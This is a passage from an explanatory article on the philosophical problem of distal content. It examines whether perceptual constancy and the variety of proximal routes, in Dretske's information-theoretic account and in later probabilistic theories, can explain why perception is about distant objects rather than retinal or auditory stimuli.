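# Perceptual constancy and multiple proximal routes as a solution to the problem of distal content

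## What is the problem of distal content?

The problem of distal content, or distality problem, is a problem in the philosophy of mind about the objects of perception and thought. When someone sees a snake, light leaves the snake's skin, an image forms on the retina, and impulses travel along the optic nerve. The perception depends on these intermediate causes, but it is a perception of the snake, not of them. Philosophers call the snake the distal cause because it is at the far end of the causal chain, and the retinal image a proximal cause because it is close to the perceiver's brain. The problem is to explain why the perception is about the distal cause rather than a proximal one.

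The question is most pressing for people who think that causes explain content, that is, what a perception or thought is about and how it represents that thing as being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates the current interest in such theories to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe, who argued against the older idea that a representation stands for whatever it resembles. A photograph of Judy resembles her identical twin Trudy just as much, but it is a photograph of Judy because she played the right causal role in producing it. The American philosophers Fred Dretske and Jerry Fodor developed much fuller causal theories in the 1980s. These theories are meant to state the conditions for content without using words like "means" or "about", so that a purely physical thing, such as a brain or a robot, could meet them. This rules out solving the distality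 problem by saying that perceivers simply take their perceptions to be of snakes, since taking a perception to be of a snake already requires a thought with content.

### One chain and its links

Dretske's example, in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, is a doorbell. A visitor presses a button, which closes a circuit and rings the bell. The ringing makes the air vibrate, the air moves the eardrum of somebody inside, and after further steps in the ear and auditory nerve, a state N occurs in that person's brain. She hears the bell, but nobody would ordinarily say that she hears the button go down, let alone her eardrum. In a passage quoted in The Brains Blog's *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*, Dretske asks what makes the bell "so special that we designate it as the thing heard", when the experience also carries information about the button.

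A theory can err by placing the content too far out, at the button, or too close in, at the eardrum. Dretske treated the two errors separately and conceded that his reason for excluding the button did not exclude the eardrum. The error of placing the content too close in is the one that matters for what follows, and two terms help describe it. A distal property is a property of something in the world at the far end of the causal chain, here the bell's ringing. The proximal stimulus is whatever reaches the system's input surface, here the pattern of pressure on the eardrum.

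The simplest causal theory offers no way of choosing between them. On this theory, which Fodor called the crude causal theory and stated in order to improve on it, a type of mental symbol expresses the property whose instances reliably cause the symbol to occur. Ringing bells reliably cause N, but so do air vibrations of the right kind, the matching movements of the eardrum and, as long as the wiring works, presses of the button, so every link satisfies the condition. As Garson remarks in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, nobody accepts the crude theory, but the same problem arises for the more refined theories that people do accept.

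One might try to repair the causal theory by counting only causes that operate in normal conditions. This excludes drugs and electrodes, which can also produce brain states, and the fox that somebody glimpses through fog and takes for a dog. But the retinas and eardrums are also involved in normal conditions, so, as the article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes clear, the restriction does not rule out the intermediate links in the causal chain.

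### Information and the xerox principle

Dretske built his theory on information, a notion that he adapted from the mathematical theory of communication. Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983) contains the definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

Pr(s is F | r, k) = 1, and Pr(s is F | k) < 1.

Here s is the thing at the source, F is a property of it, and k is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities there. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, the probability of petrol in the tank is 1. The second condition means that a signal carries no information that the receiver's knowledge had already settled. What a signal carries also depends on k. Suppose a chess player knows that her opponent has moved a knight, and that the opponent's other pieces occupy all but two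 of the squares it could have reached. For her, a signal that the knight is not on one of those two squares carries the information that it is on the other. For somebody without that knowledge, the same signal carries only the information that the knight is not on the first square. Because the probability has to be 1, nothing can carry the information that s is F unless s is F, so for Dretske false information is not a kind of information.

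A threshold below 1 has awkward results, even though requiring exactly 1 seems excessive. Suppose the threshold were 0.9. A signal could then make it 0.91 probable that s is F and 0.91 probable that s is G, and so carry both pieces of information. If the two are independent, the probability that s is both F and G is only about 0.83, so the signal would not carry the information that s is both. A threshold below 1 also weakens the connection between information and knowledge. If someone draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, she does not know that it is red, and Dretske saw no reason to say that she has the information that it is.

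His remaining reason concerns chains, and it is the one that bears on distal content. Dretske accepted the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. A perfect photocopy of a perfect photocopy loses nothing of the original. With a threshold of 0.9 the principle fails, since two links with a probability of 0.91 each can give a probability of only about 0.83 from end to end. C would then not carry the information that A, even though each link met the threshold.

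An obvious objection is that no real signal makes anything certain. Dretske answered that claims about information always hold some background conditions fixed, which he called the "channel conditions". A voltmeter's spring could in principle weaken or break, but an engineer who describes the instrument as a noiseless channel sets such possibilities aside. Dretske admitted that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly pragmatic. The claims about the doorbell depend on holding fixed that the wiring is sound and the listener's ear is healthy.

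The xerox principle can now be applied along the whole chain. N carries the information that the eardrum moved in a certain way. That movement carries the information that the air vibrated in a certain way, the vibration carries the information that the bell rang, and the ringing carries the information that somebody pressed the button. By three applications of the principle, N carries all four pieces of information, each with probability 1. Dretske himself drew a shorter version of this conclusion, about the sound pattern, the bell and the button, and thought it correct. A signal can carry more than one piece of information. For example, whatever carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle.

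A state can carry information about both a bell and an eardrum, but hearing a bell is not also hearing an eardrum. Dretske therefore needed a rule to pick out one piece of information as the content. As Cummins (1989) in *Covariance III* summarizes the rule from Dretske's 1981 book, the content of a cognitive state is the piece of information it carries that is nested in no other piece it carries. One piece of information is nested in another if any state that carries the second must also carry the first, as "rectangle" is nested in "square". The rule works well for shapes, because a state that carries both gets the content "square".

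This proposal gives the wrong answer for the doorbell. The information that the button is pressed is nested in the information that the bell is ringing, which is nested in information about the vibration of the air, which is nested in information about the movement of the eardrum. Only the information about the eardrum is nested in no other, or, if we divide the chain more finely, the information about some event in the auditory nerve. The bell could be the content only if N did not carry information about any particular movement of the eardrum, so Dretske's solution depends on variety in the stimuli.

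### Which link, and which property

Which link a state represents is a separate question from which property it represents that link as having. The standard example is the toad, which snaps at worms. A cluster of cells in its midbrain, the T5(2) cells, becomes active when a worm is in view. The philosopher Karen Neander, who developed one of the leading theories of content for such cases, holds that this activity represents a small elongated object moving parallel to its longest axis. Others think it represents an edible snack, and still others a worm. They disagree about the property but, as Garson points out, agree that the state is about the thing in front of the toad. The distality problem is to explain what justifies that agreement, given that a worm-shaped image on the toad's retina also precedes the activity every time. Some philosophers call the dispute about the property the "vertical"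 problem and the distality problem the "horizontal" one.

The toad also shows that an appeal to biological function does little on its own to solve the problem. Roughly, on Neander's theory, a state represents a given thing when some mechanism in the animal has the function of producing the state in response to that thing, and a mechanism's functions are whatever natural selection favoured it for doing. Toads get their nourishment from worms and not from retinal images, but ancestral toads caught worms because their cells responded to worm-shaped images. Selection favoured a mechanism that responded to the images and, through them, to the worms, so on Garson's account it has the function of responding to both. Neander added a condition to meet this difficulty, but Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, argues that her theory still does not escape it. He regards distality as a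 fundamental problem for all "input-oriented" theories, roughly those that look for the content of a perception in what produces it.

Causal theories also face the disjunction problem, whose best-known form is Fodor's. A cat in poor light can cause the state that dogs usually cause. If states represent whatever causes them, that state represents "dog or cat", and the perceiver has made no mistake. But people do make such mistakes, so a theory needs a reason to assign the content "dog" and not "dog or cat".

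Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, distinguish the disjunction problem from the problem of distal content by time. "Dog" and "dog or cat" are competing descriptions of the same stage in the causal chain, whereas the dog and the retinal image belong to different stages. The two problems overlap if a perception of a dog is taken to be about the disjunction of all the images and sounds through which dogs can cause it. This proposal causes trouble for Dretske's solution.

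Roche and Sober also tested eight theories that explain content using only probabilities and causal order, along with 240 hybrids of them. For example, one theory says that the content of a belief is whatever has probability 1 given the belief, and another says that it is whatever has the highest probability given the belief. To handle the distality problem, a theory had only to give the right verdict, that the belief is about the dog and not an earlier or later link in the causal chain, for at least one possible belief and one possible assignment of probabilities. Some of the theories met this standard, and some met the corresponding standard for the disjunction problem, but none met both. Since one favourable example would have been enough, it is hard to blame the failure on an unlucky choice of example.

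Part of the difficulty is visible in an assumption that Roche and Sober make about such chains. Once the retinal state has occurred, the presence of the dog makes no further difference to the probability of the belief:

Pr(belief | retinal state and dog) = Pr(belief | retinal state).

The retinal state is therefore at least as good a predictor of the belief as the dog is, so a theorist who looks for the cause that makes the belief most probable will never have a reason to prefer the dog. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián find a closely related fault in newer informational theories that focus on cognitive science, and they attribute it to those theories relying only on information. Neither result applies to a theory that uses something in addition to probabilities.

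### Perceptual constancy

The doorbell chain has one sound and one movement of the eardrum, but in perception an object often looks the same while the stimulation it causes changes. A sheet of white paper looks white both in the garden at noon and in a dim room, although it sends far more light to the eye in the garden. A lump of coal in full sun can send more light to the eye than white paper does indoors, and it still looks black. Similarly, a tennis ball two metres away casts a retinal image about half as wide as it does at one metre, but it does not seem to shrink by half as it rolls away.

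In perceptual constancy, the perceptual state stays roughly the same when the proximal stimulus varies but the distal property does not. The light that reaches the eye from the paper is different in the garden and in the room, but the paper's white surface and the perceptual state are the same in both places.

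## How is variety in the stimuli supposed to fix content on the distant object?

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske used a distinction between primary and secondary representation to exclude the button, and appealed to perceptual constancy to exclude the eardrum. Later in the book he added an argument about beliefs that depends on how many ways there are to acquire a belief.

### The bell and the button

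Dretske asked how the listener's state N comes to carry information about both the bell and the button. In passages from the book quoted on The Brains Blog, he imagines short-circuiting the doorbell's wires, so that the bell sometimes rings when nobody is at the door. Suppose the fault causes four out of every ten rings. N still occurs only when the bell rings, so Pr(bell rings | N) is still 1. But Pr(button pressed | N) is now only 0.6, so N no longer carries the information that somebody pressed the button.

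Dretske concluded that N's information about the button had depended all along on the link between the button and the bell, while its information about the bell had not. On his general definition, a state gives primary representation to B and secondary representation to P if its information about P depends on the informational relation between B and P but its information about B does not. We hear whatever our auditory experience gives primary representation.

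The distinction allows for hearing buttons. If the button is rusty and squeaks loudly, the listener can hear somebody press it whether or not it is connected to the bell. Her information about the button then does not depend on the bell, so her experience gives primary representation to the button too.

But the same test gives the wrong result for the eardrum. If a recording of the bell, played through earphones, moves the listener's eardrum just as the ringing bell would, N still carries the information that the eardrum moved in that way, but not that a bell is ringing. N's information about the bell therefore depends on the link between the bell and the eardrum, just as its information about the button depended on the link between the button and the bell. By Dretske's definition, N gives primary representation to the eardrum's movement and only secondary representation to the bell's ringing,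 which is why Dretske concedes that the distinction does not exclude the eardrum.

One could rule out the eardrum by definition. Bogdan (1986), in *The Objects of Perception*, finds something like this in the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, whose 1957 book *Perceiving* explained the objects of perception in purely causal terms. Chisholm counted a thing as a proper stimulus for vision only if light travels from it to the eye without bouncing off anything else, which excludes light waves themselves and electrodes in the brain. Bogdan objects that such conditions are "external to the way sensory perception works". Chisholm picks out the distal object, but nothing in his account of sensing explains why that object is the right one. Dretske's appeal to constancy avoids this objection because it starts from how sensory states respond to stimulation.

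### The argument from constancy

Dretske's premise is that our visual experience of an object "can, and generally does, remain unchanged in response to quite different proximal stimulation". Suppose that an experience E follows one pattern of stimulation on Monday and a different pattern on Tuesday. Information requires a probability of 1, and E makes neither pattern certain, so E does not carry the information that Monday's pattern occurred, or that Tuesday's did. E therefore cannot give primary representation to any particular pattern. But if the object had the same size on both days, and E occurs only when objects have that size, E does carry information about the size. The object is the nearest remaining link in the causal chain, so Dretske concluded that the experience represents the object's properties.

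Suppose, for example, that a creature meets objects that are either 1 cm or 2 cm tall and either 10 cm or 20 cm away, with all four combinations equally likely. An object's visual angle, which is how much of the field of view it takes up, depends on its height divided by its distance. The creature is in state R when and only when the object is 1 cm tall.

| Height | Distance | Height divided by distance | Does R occur? |
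|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 10 cm | 0.10 | Yes |
| 1 cm | 20 cm | 0.05 | Yes |
| 2 cm | 10 cm | 0.20 | No |
| 2 cm | 20 cm | 0.10 | No |

If we ignore R, the probability that the object is 1 cm tall is 1/2. Given R, it is 1, so R carries the information that the object is 1 cm tall. But R occurs equally often with a ratio of 0.10 and a ratio of 0.05, so the probability of each, given R, is 1/2. R therefore does not carry the information that the ratio is 0.10, or that it is 0.05. The probability of a ratio of 0.10 is also 1/2 if we ignore R, so R is no evidence about whether the ratio is 0.10.

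A creature without size constancy might instead have a state Q that occurs whenever the ratio is 0.10. Given Q, the ratio is certain, but the object is equally likely to be 1 cm tall at 10 cm or 2 cm tall at 20 cm. Q therefore carries information about the visual angle but not the height. The objects and the light are the same for both creatures, so the difference between Q and R comes entirely from how each creature processes its input.

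### Where the information comes from

R can carry information about height, even though the visual angle does not, because the creature is also sensitive to something that depends on distance. If the angle were its only input, R could not carry this information, since a 1 cm object at 10 cm and a 2 cm object at 20 cm have the same visual angle. Suppose that a signal from the creature's eye muscles indicates whether the object is near or far, since eyes turn inwards to look at near things. R then occurs when the ratio of height to distance is 0.10 and the signal is "near", and when the ratio is 0.05 and the signal is "far". Each of these combined inputs makes it certain that the object is 1 cm tall, and R adds no information to them. Because R is the same response to both, it does not carry the information that either one in particular occurred. Dretske's argument therefore still works when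 "the stimulus" means everything that reaches the creature, not just the light.

This agrees with Dretske's (1981) account of human vision in *Sensation and Perception*, a chapter of the same book. He granted that the light reaching the eyes is often "equivocal", meaning that it could have come from more than one scene, but he denied that our visual experience must therefore be equivocal, because it does not depend only on light. If someone tilts her head while looking at an upright pole, its image tilts on her retina, but the pole still looks upright because her visual system combines the image with signals about the position of her head and body. He also pointed out that the visual system combines signals over time. When we move, for example, the images of near objects shift more than those of distant ones, which provides information about distance that a single image might lack.

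Dretske did not claim that every state with many causes represents something distant, and his example of a device that helps learner drivers change gear illustrates why he could not. A speedometer can show any whole number of miles per hour from 0 to 99, and a converter connected to it plays one of four tones. The third tone sounds when the speed is from 25 to 49. If all 100 speeds are equally likely, the probability of each of the 25 speeds in this range, given the third tone, is 1/25. The tone therefore carries the information that the car is travelling at between 25 and 49 miles per hour, but not that the speedometer's pointer is at any particular position.

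If that were enough for distal content, the tone would represent the car's speed and not the pointer's position. But the tone also makes it certain that the pointer is somewhere between 25 and 49 on the dial, which is just as simple a condition as the car's speed being in that range. So the variety in the pointer's positions does not favour the car over the pointer. Dretske used the device for a different purpose, to show how a system can classify things by discarding information about their differences.

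Perception has to differ from the gear device in some way, and Dretske's 1983 précis suggests how. He imagines a friend who always announces himself with three quick knocks, a pause, and three more quick knocks. The temporal pattern of the knocks causes the belief that the friend has arrived, so the cause is an obvious physical property. In more complex systems, Dretske says, indefinitely many sensory inputs can lead to the same cognitive outcome without sharing any identifiable physical property, apart from relational ones. A theorist can then describe the cause only by mentioning the information that all of the inputs carry. The constancy argument needs this lack of a common property as well as variety in the stimuli. If the stimuli for R had a simple property in common, as the 25 positions of the pointer do, that property would be as good a candidate as the object for what R represents.

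### How constant does experience have to be?

Dretske's premise that experience stays unchanged is too strong for ordinary perception. *Perceptual Constancy* points out that people's perceptual responses in standard cases of constancy are not entirely constant. When part of a coffee cup is in shadow, a viewer can see the shadow's edge, so her perceptual response to the shaded part must differ from her response to the rest. A telephone pole also does not look the same in every size-related way at 1 metre as at 100 metres. If the argument required the whole experience to stay the same, it would apply to very few cases.

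A natural reply is that only part of the experience has to stay the same. Dretske compared sensory experience to a photograph, which carries many pieces of information at once. A photograph of a cup of coffee shows roughly how much coffee there is and the cup's shape, while the sentence "The cup has coffee in it" conveys neither. Likewise, an experience of a telephone pole can carry information about both its height and its distance. The part that carries information about height can stay the same while the part that carries information about distance changes.

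This reply raises a problem, because the experience as a whole now carries more information about the stimulus. Suppose that the creature in the example has an experience E that occurs only when an object is 1 cm tall and 10 cm away. Given E, the ratio of height to distance must be 0.10, so E also carries information about a particular visual angle. Dretske's rule that the content is the piece of information nested in no other solves this problem. The information about the angle is nested in the information about height and distance, because anything that carries the information that an object is 1 cm tall and 10 cm away also carries the information that the ratio is 0.10, but not the reverse. The rule therefore does not select the angle.

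The rule gives no answer, however, if we compare the height and distance with the creature's whole input. If the eye-muscle signal is its only source of information about distance, E occurs only when the ratio is 0.10 and the signal is "near". That input makes the height and distance certain, and vice versa, so each piece of information is nested in the other. The rule can select the object only if the same experience can arise in more than one way. A creature might, for example, judge distance sometimes from the difference between the images in its two eyes and sometimes from the way an image shifts as its head moves. If either could produce E, E would not make it certain which had done so. For richer experiences, therefore, the same height at the same distance must be able to produce different inputs, in addition to objects of the same height producing different visual angles.

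### Elmer and the voltmeter

Dretske's other argument is about beliefs. Someone who believes that Elmer has died may have read it in a newspaper, heard it from a friend or seen it happen, and we can't tell which from the belief alone. Dretske called this the "muteness" of a belief about its causal origin. Suppose that the three routes are equally likely and always accurate. Given the belief, the probability that Elmer has died is 1, while the probability that a newspaper reported it to her is only 1/3. The belief therefore carries the information that Elmer has died, but not that a newspaper said so.

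Dretske contrasted this with a voltmeter. A voltage across the instrument's terminals drives a current through it, the current induces a magnetic field, and the field turns an armature, which moves the pointer. The voltage has no other way to affect the pointer, so the pointer's position carries information about the current, the field and the torque on the armature as well as the voltage. Dretske held that a system can have beliefs about distant things only if it can extract the same information from a variety of signals, an ability he called "plasticity". He thought most information-processing systems lack this ability, and concluded that this is why voltmeters have no beliefs.

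Newspapers and friends make mistakes, so the assumption that the information is always accurate is a strong one. In the précis, Dretske discusses a gullible man who will believe almost anything people tell him, including that there are three elephants in his back garden. His belief does not carry the information that there are elephants there, because he would have it whether or not there were any. Dretske therefore identified the content of a belief with the kind of information that a type of brain structure came to carry through learning, rather than with the information the belief carries on each occasion. Similarly, a patch of blue ink on a map means water even where the mapmaker has put it in the wrong place, because the role of blue ink on maps is to carry information about water.

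The argument about Elmer therefore has to apply to the period when the brain structure acquired its role. The précis describes that period as one of great variety. A child learning what a bird is sees birds of many colours and shapes, in many positions and doing many things, and learns to respond to them all in the same way. But she perceives most of them by sight, so the variety in this example is mostly in the stimuli and only slightly in the senses that deliver them.

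### Many stimuli and many channels

Variety in the stimuli is different from variety in the channels, though Dretske's examples often combine the two. The constancy argument needs many stimuli for the same distal property, and a single channel can provide them. Light alone can produce many different retinal images of the same ball. Even when perception uses several channels, they may work together rather than as alternatives. For example, a pole looks upright because the visual system combines a retinal image with signals about the tilt of the head, so neither channel is a separate route to the experience.

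The Elmer argument needs alternative routes, but the routes do not all have to use different channels. Reading a newspaper and watching Elmer die both depend on sight, and only the friend's report depends on hearing. Where the routes differ matters, because a belief carries information about any link they all share. If the friend learned of Elmer's death from the newspaper, and nobody saw him die, then the newspaper report is part of every route. The belief would then carry the information that the newspaper had reported the death, even though some people read the news and others heard it.

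The same reasoning explains what a further channel adds to constancy. Suppose a listener can recognise the ringing of a bell from the next room, through a closed door, or over the noise of a party. Her eardrum moves differently each time, so her state does not carry the information that it moved in any particular way. But if she can detect the bell only by hearing it, the state still carries the information that her eardrum moved in some way, however much the sounds vary. If she can also detect the ringing by watching through a soundproof window as the hammer strikes the bell, the same state can occur while her eardrum is still. The state then carries the information that the bell is ringing without carrying the information that her eardrum moved.

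## Does the state still carry information about the whole set of proximal stimuli?

If the listener can either hear the bell or watch its hammer, her state no longer guarantees that her eardrum moved. It does guarantee that either her eardrum moved in one of the ways that ringing bells produce or her retina received an image of a hammer striking a bell. The extra channel lengthens the list of possible proximal stimuli, but if a state R can only come about through some proximal stimulus, R still carries the information that one of the stimuli on its list occurred.

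The main objection to Dretske's solution is that the state still carries information about the proximal disjunction, the condition that at least one stimulus in the set occurred. For the creature that detects height, the set contains a ratio of 0.10 with the eye-muscle signal "near" and a ratio of 0.05 with the signal "far". Given R, the probability that one of these inputs occurred is 1. If we ignore R, it is 1/2. R therefore satisfies both parts of Dretske's definition, just as it does for the information that the object is 1 cm tall.

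Dretske could not reply that disjunctions do not count as information, because he remarks in his 1983 précis that whatever carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a circle or a square. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, state the objection for a frog whose neural state can follow any of several retinal states, each of which a fly can cause. The neural state indicates that a fly is present and that one of the retinal states occurred, but not which one. They report that Dretske recognised the difficulty and tried to solve it by appealing to "specificity" and, in later work, to function.

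### Specificity

One way to make specificity precise is Dretske's 1981 rule that the content is the piece of information nested in no other. In the example, the creature always has an object in view and the eye-muscle signal is always right, so an object is 1 cm tall when and only when one of the two inputs occurs. The information that the object is 1 cm tall and the information that one of the inputs occurs are therefore nested in each other, and the rule does not determine which one is the content.

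The result is worse for Dretske if we make the example more realistic. Suppose a 1 cm object is sometimes behind a leaf, where the creature cannot see it. The presence of a 1 cm object no longer guarantees that either input occurs, but either input still guarantees that a 1 cm object is present. The information about height is now nested in the information about the inputs, but not the other way round, so the rule selects the proximal disjunction. The rule fails in the same way for the doorbell, where it selects the eardrum.

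In another sense, "1 cm tall" is more specific than "this input or that one", because it names one condition rather than two. Preferring contents that are specific in this sense is a different proposal and needs its own defence.

### What happens when the creature makes mistakes

So far the object and the proximal disjunction have been equally certain, given R, but this changes when the creature makes mistakes. Suppose the eye-muscle signal is occasionally wrong, so that a 2 cm object at 20 cm sometimes comes with the signal "near". The ratio is 0.10, so the input is the same as for a 1 cm object at 10 cm, and R occurs. If 2 in every 100 occurrences of R arise this way, the probability that the object is 1 cm tall, given R, falls to 0.98. The probability of the proximal disjunction stays at 1, because one of the two inputs occurs in the misleading cases too. On Dretske's definition, R then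 carries the information that one of the inputs occurred, but not that the object is 1 cm tall.

Dretske could treat the reliability of the signal as a channel condition, which would bring the 0.98 back to 1. But that would only restore the tie, and treating reliability this way is harder to justify for an error that happens 2 percent of the time in ordinary use than for a voltmeter's spring that might one day break.

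We can state the comparison generally. Let D be the distal condition and P the proximal disjunction. Both probabilities include the cases in which D and P are true together, so these cancel out when we subtract:

Pr(P | R) − Pr(D | R) = Pr(P and not D | R) − Pr(D and not P | R).

The first term on the right covers misleading stimuli. The last covers occurrences of R without any stimulus on the list, when the distal condition happens to hold. If R can occur only through a stimulus on the list, the last term is 0 and Pr(P | R) is 1, so the distal condition can never do better than the proximal disjunction. It does equally well only if R never occurs without the distal condition.

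The assumption that R always comes through a stimulus is not quite true of brains, which have some random activity. Suppose that of every 100 occurrences of R, 1 is random and 2 are due to misleading signals, and that a 1 cm object is present in half of the random cases. Then, given R, the probability of the proximal disjunction is 0.99, and the probability that the object is 1 cm tall is 0.975. The second probability would be higher only if random cases with a 1 cm object present were more common than misleading ones, and it would be strange if the content of perception depended on that.

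*Disjunction and Distality* has an example of how much randomness this can take. One of the eight basic theories that Roche and Sober tested, on which a belief's content is whatever has the highest probability given the belief, did handle the distality problem. In the case they constructed to prove this, the right content has a probability of about 0.68 given the belief, and the proximal cause about 0.63, so the belief occurs without the proximal cause about 37 percent of the time. Roche and Sober warn that no realistic case of this kind may exist. If the proximal cause is the whole list of stimuli, more than a third of the belief's occurrences would have to come about without any of the stimuli that normally produce it.

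A referee suggested to Roche and Sober that variety in the stimuli supports this theory, because an object that causes different retinal states on different occasions is more probable, given the belief, than any one of those states. This is close to Dretske's argument from constancy. Roche and Sober reply that the object may still be no more probable than the disjunction of the retinal states. They add that the theory does not solve the disjunction problem, since "dog or cat" is more probable than "dog" whenever cats sometimes cause the belief. Both problems arise because adding an alternative to a disjunction can never make it less probable, so a theory that selects content by highest probability will tend to favour long disjunctions.

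### Theories that compare probabilities

Some more recent theories drop Dretske's requirement that the probability be 1. Artiga and Sebastián discuss three of them, by Chris Eliasmith, Marius Usher and Robert Rupert. In Usher's version, a state R represents S if it meets two conditions:

1. R is more probable given S than given anything else.
2. S is more probable given R than given any other representation.

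The second condition is meant to prevent a state that responds to all mammals from representing dogs, even if dogs trigger it more reliably than other mammals do. If the animal also has a state that responds mainly to dogs, a dog is more probable given that state than given the mammal state.

Variety in the stimuli does not help these theories. It lowers the probability of each stimulus given R, but the first condition concerns the probability of R given the stimulus. In the example, the probability of R is 1 given a ratio of 0.10 and the signal "near". If 1 cm objects are out of sight a tenth of the time, the probability of R given a 1 cm object is 0.9. One particular stimulus therefore does better than the object on the first condition, and the objector does not need the disjunction. The second condition does not help either, because it compares R with other representations, not the object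 with the stimulus.

Artiga and Sebastián use the example of the fusiform face area, a brain region that most neuroscientists take to represent faces. Suppose a network there is active when, and usually only when, a face is in view. Certain cells in the thalamus, which passes visual signals to the cortex, are also active whenever a face is in view. Artiga and Sebastián argue that the network will normally depend more closely on these cells than on faces, so the theories imply that it represents activity in another part of the brain. Even if a theorist could find a principled way to exclude brain states, "face-looking thing" would still be a better candidate than "face".

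They present this as plausible and do not prove it, as Roche and Sober point out. Roche and Sober's proof takes their assumption about causal chains, that the distal condition D makes no difference to R once the proximal cause P is settled, and adds that P makes R more probable. It follows that

Pr(R | D) = Pr(R | P) × Pr(P | D) + Pr(R | not P) × Pr(not P | D).

Pr(R | D) is a weighted average of Pr(R | P) and the smaller Pr(R | not P), so it is lower than Pr(R | P) unless D guarantees P. This assumes that D affects the probability of R only through whether P holds. The assumption can fail when P is a disjunction, since some stimuli on the list may cause R more reliably than others, and D may make those more likely. But Pr(R | D) is then an average over the particular stimuli through which the object acts and the cases where there is no such stimulus, so at least one of these must make R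 at least as probable as the object does.

Defenders of the newer theories might insist that a state that represents faces will depend more closely on faces than on things that look like faces. Artiga and Sebastián reply that a state does not have to depend most closely on what it represents. Predators avoid the harmless dronefly because it looks like a honeybee. Suppose that a predator's bee-detecting state occurs 60 percent of the time with either insect, and that 60 percent of these insects are droneflies. When the state occurs, the insect is then a dronefly with probability 0.6 and a bee with probability 0.4. But if the state represents harmless food, it is hard to explain why the predator leaves the insect alone.

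Rupert and Eliasmith each propose a solution, and Artiga and Sebastián reject both. Rupert restricts his theory to representations of natural kinds, roughly the kinds of thing that feature in successful sciences. Artiga and Sebastián reply that the problem remains if photons and types of neural state are natural kinds, and that if they are not, the theory wrongly implies that nobody can represent them. Eliasmith excludes from a state's content anything related to the state by a computation inside the system. Artiga and Sebastián object that many people define computations in terms of representations, which would make the condition circular. The condition would also rule out states that really do represent the brain or body, and it would not exclude external items such as photons.

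They suggest that a theory should appeal to function, since a state may have the function of representing something distant even if it depends more closely on something nearer. They admit that this raises a problem for informational theories. If states tend to depend most on their nearest causes but to represent distant ones, it is not clear that information helps to fix content.

Roche and Sober also tried standard measures of correlation and mutual information, but these failed the distality problem too. They found one purely probabilistic theory that handles both the distality and disjunction problems. It measures how far the belief raises the square of a candidate's probability. They do not recommend it, because there is no reason to square the probabilities rather than cube them, and because it fails a slightly harder version of the disjunction problem, in which each of the competing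 causes must make the belief more probable.

### Should we prefer contents that are not disjunctive?

In a comment on The Brains Blog, the philosopher Dan Ryder rejects the obvious reply to the objection, that we should prefer "1 cm tall" to a list of inputs whenever both fit because it is a simpler content. He argues that some of our representations are disjunctive. The word "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and somebody with the ordinary concept of jade can apply it correctly to either. Ryder thinks colour concepts are a more radical example. A rule that excludes disjunctive contents would assign the wrong contents to all of these concepts.

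Ryder's examples refute a ban on disjunctive contents, but they may not refute a preference used only to break ties. The concept of jade does not carry the information that a stone is jadeite, since the stone might be nephrite. "Jadeite" is not tied with "jadeite or nephrite", so a tie-breaking rule would not select it. Such a rule could allow disjunctive contents where nothing simpler fits and still favor the distal object over a disjunction of proximal stimuli. Schulte's theory includes a preference for the least disjunctive cause, which Garson calls ad hoc.

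Colour causes more trouble for the tie-breaking rule. Artiga and Sebastián discuss metamers, surfaces that reflect different mixtures of wavelengths but have the same effect on the three types of cone cell in the eye. They think a state that responds to two such surfaces represents "this reflectance or that one". If "cones stimulated in this way" fits the state equally well, the rule selects the stimulation, because it prefers the simpler candidate. Colour constancy complicates this, because the same surface stimulates the cones differently in different light. Both candidates are then disjunctive, and the rule needs some way to measure which is more disjunctive.

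It is not obvious that there is one. Ryder says that there is no single objective line between disjunctive and non-disjunctive contents, and the height example bears him out. If we take the signal "near" to mean 10 cm and "far" to mean 20 cm, then both inputs that cause R satisfy one equation:

ratio × signalled distance = 1 cm.

The other two inputs give 2 cm. The inputs can therefore be described without an "or" and without mentioning the object's height. Anyone who prefers the object as the content needs to explain why this description is less natural than "1 cm tall", and counting the alternatives does not explain that.

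Roche and Sober offer a more precise version of the appeal to simplicity. In *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, they use the Akaike Information Criterion, a formula that statisticians use to estimate how well a model fitted to existing data will predict new data. In the form they use, a model's score is

ln Pr(data | fitted model) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters, the quantities that the model estimates from the data. Higher scores are better. Roche and Sober compare a model on which flies cause the frog's neural state with one on which ten retinal states do, each raising its probability by its own amount. The first model has one parameter and the second has ten. If the data have a probability of 1/10 on the fly model and 9/10 on the retinal model, the scores are about −3.3 and −10.1. The fly model fits worse but wins easily because it is simpler.

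In a footnote, Roche and Sober concede that the argument does not work against a retinal model on which all ten states raise the probability by the same amount. This model also has only one parameter, and with the same fit of 9/10 it scores about −1.1, which beats the fly model. It also corresponds most closely to the proximal disjunction, since it treats the ten states as one condition. Roche and Sober reply that size and shape constancy suggest that different retinal states often affect the neural state by significantly different amounts. That may be true of real perceivers, who recognise things more easily from some angles than from others. But the better constancy works, the more alike the effects of the different stimuli become. In the height example both inputs make R certain, so a single parameter is enough. The simplicity argument is therefore weakest where Dretske's premise is closest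 to true.

Even where the argument succeeds, it does not show what the state represents. Roche and Sober say they are not offering a theory of why the frog's state has the content it has. They ask which hypothesis about its content will make better predictions, and they stress that a false model can predict better than a true one. So a scientist may have good reason to describe the frog's state in terms of flies even if the state is not about flies.

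### What the stimuli have in common

Another way to favour the object starts from Dretske's remark in the précis that the varied inputs behind one outcome often share only the information they carry. In the height example, the input with the signal "near" carries the information that the object is 1 cm tall and 10 cm away, and the input with the signal "far" carries the information that it is 1 cm tall and 20 cm away. Both inputs carry the information that the object is 1 cm tall. If R represents what its causes have in common, it seems to represent the object's height, as it should.

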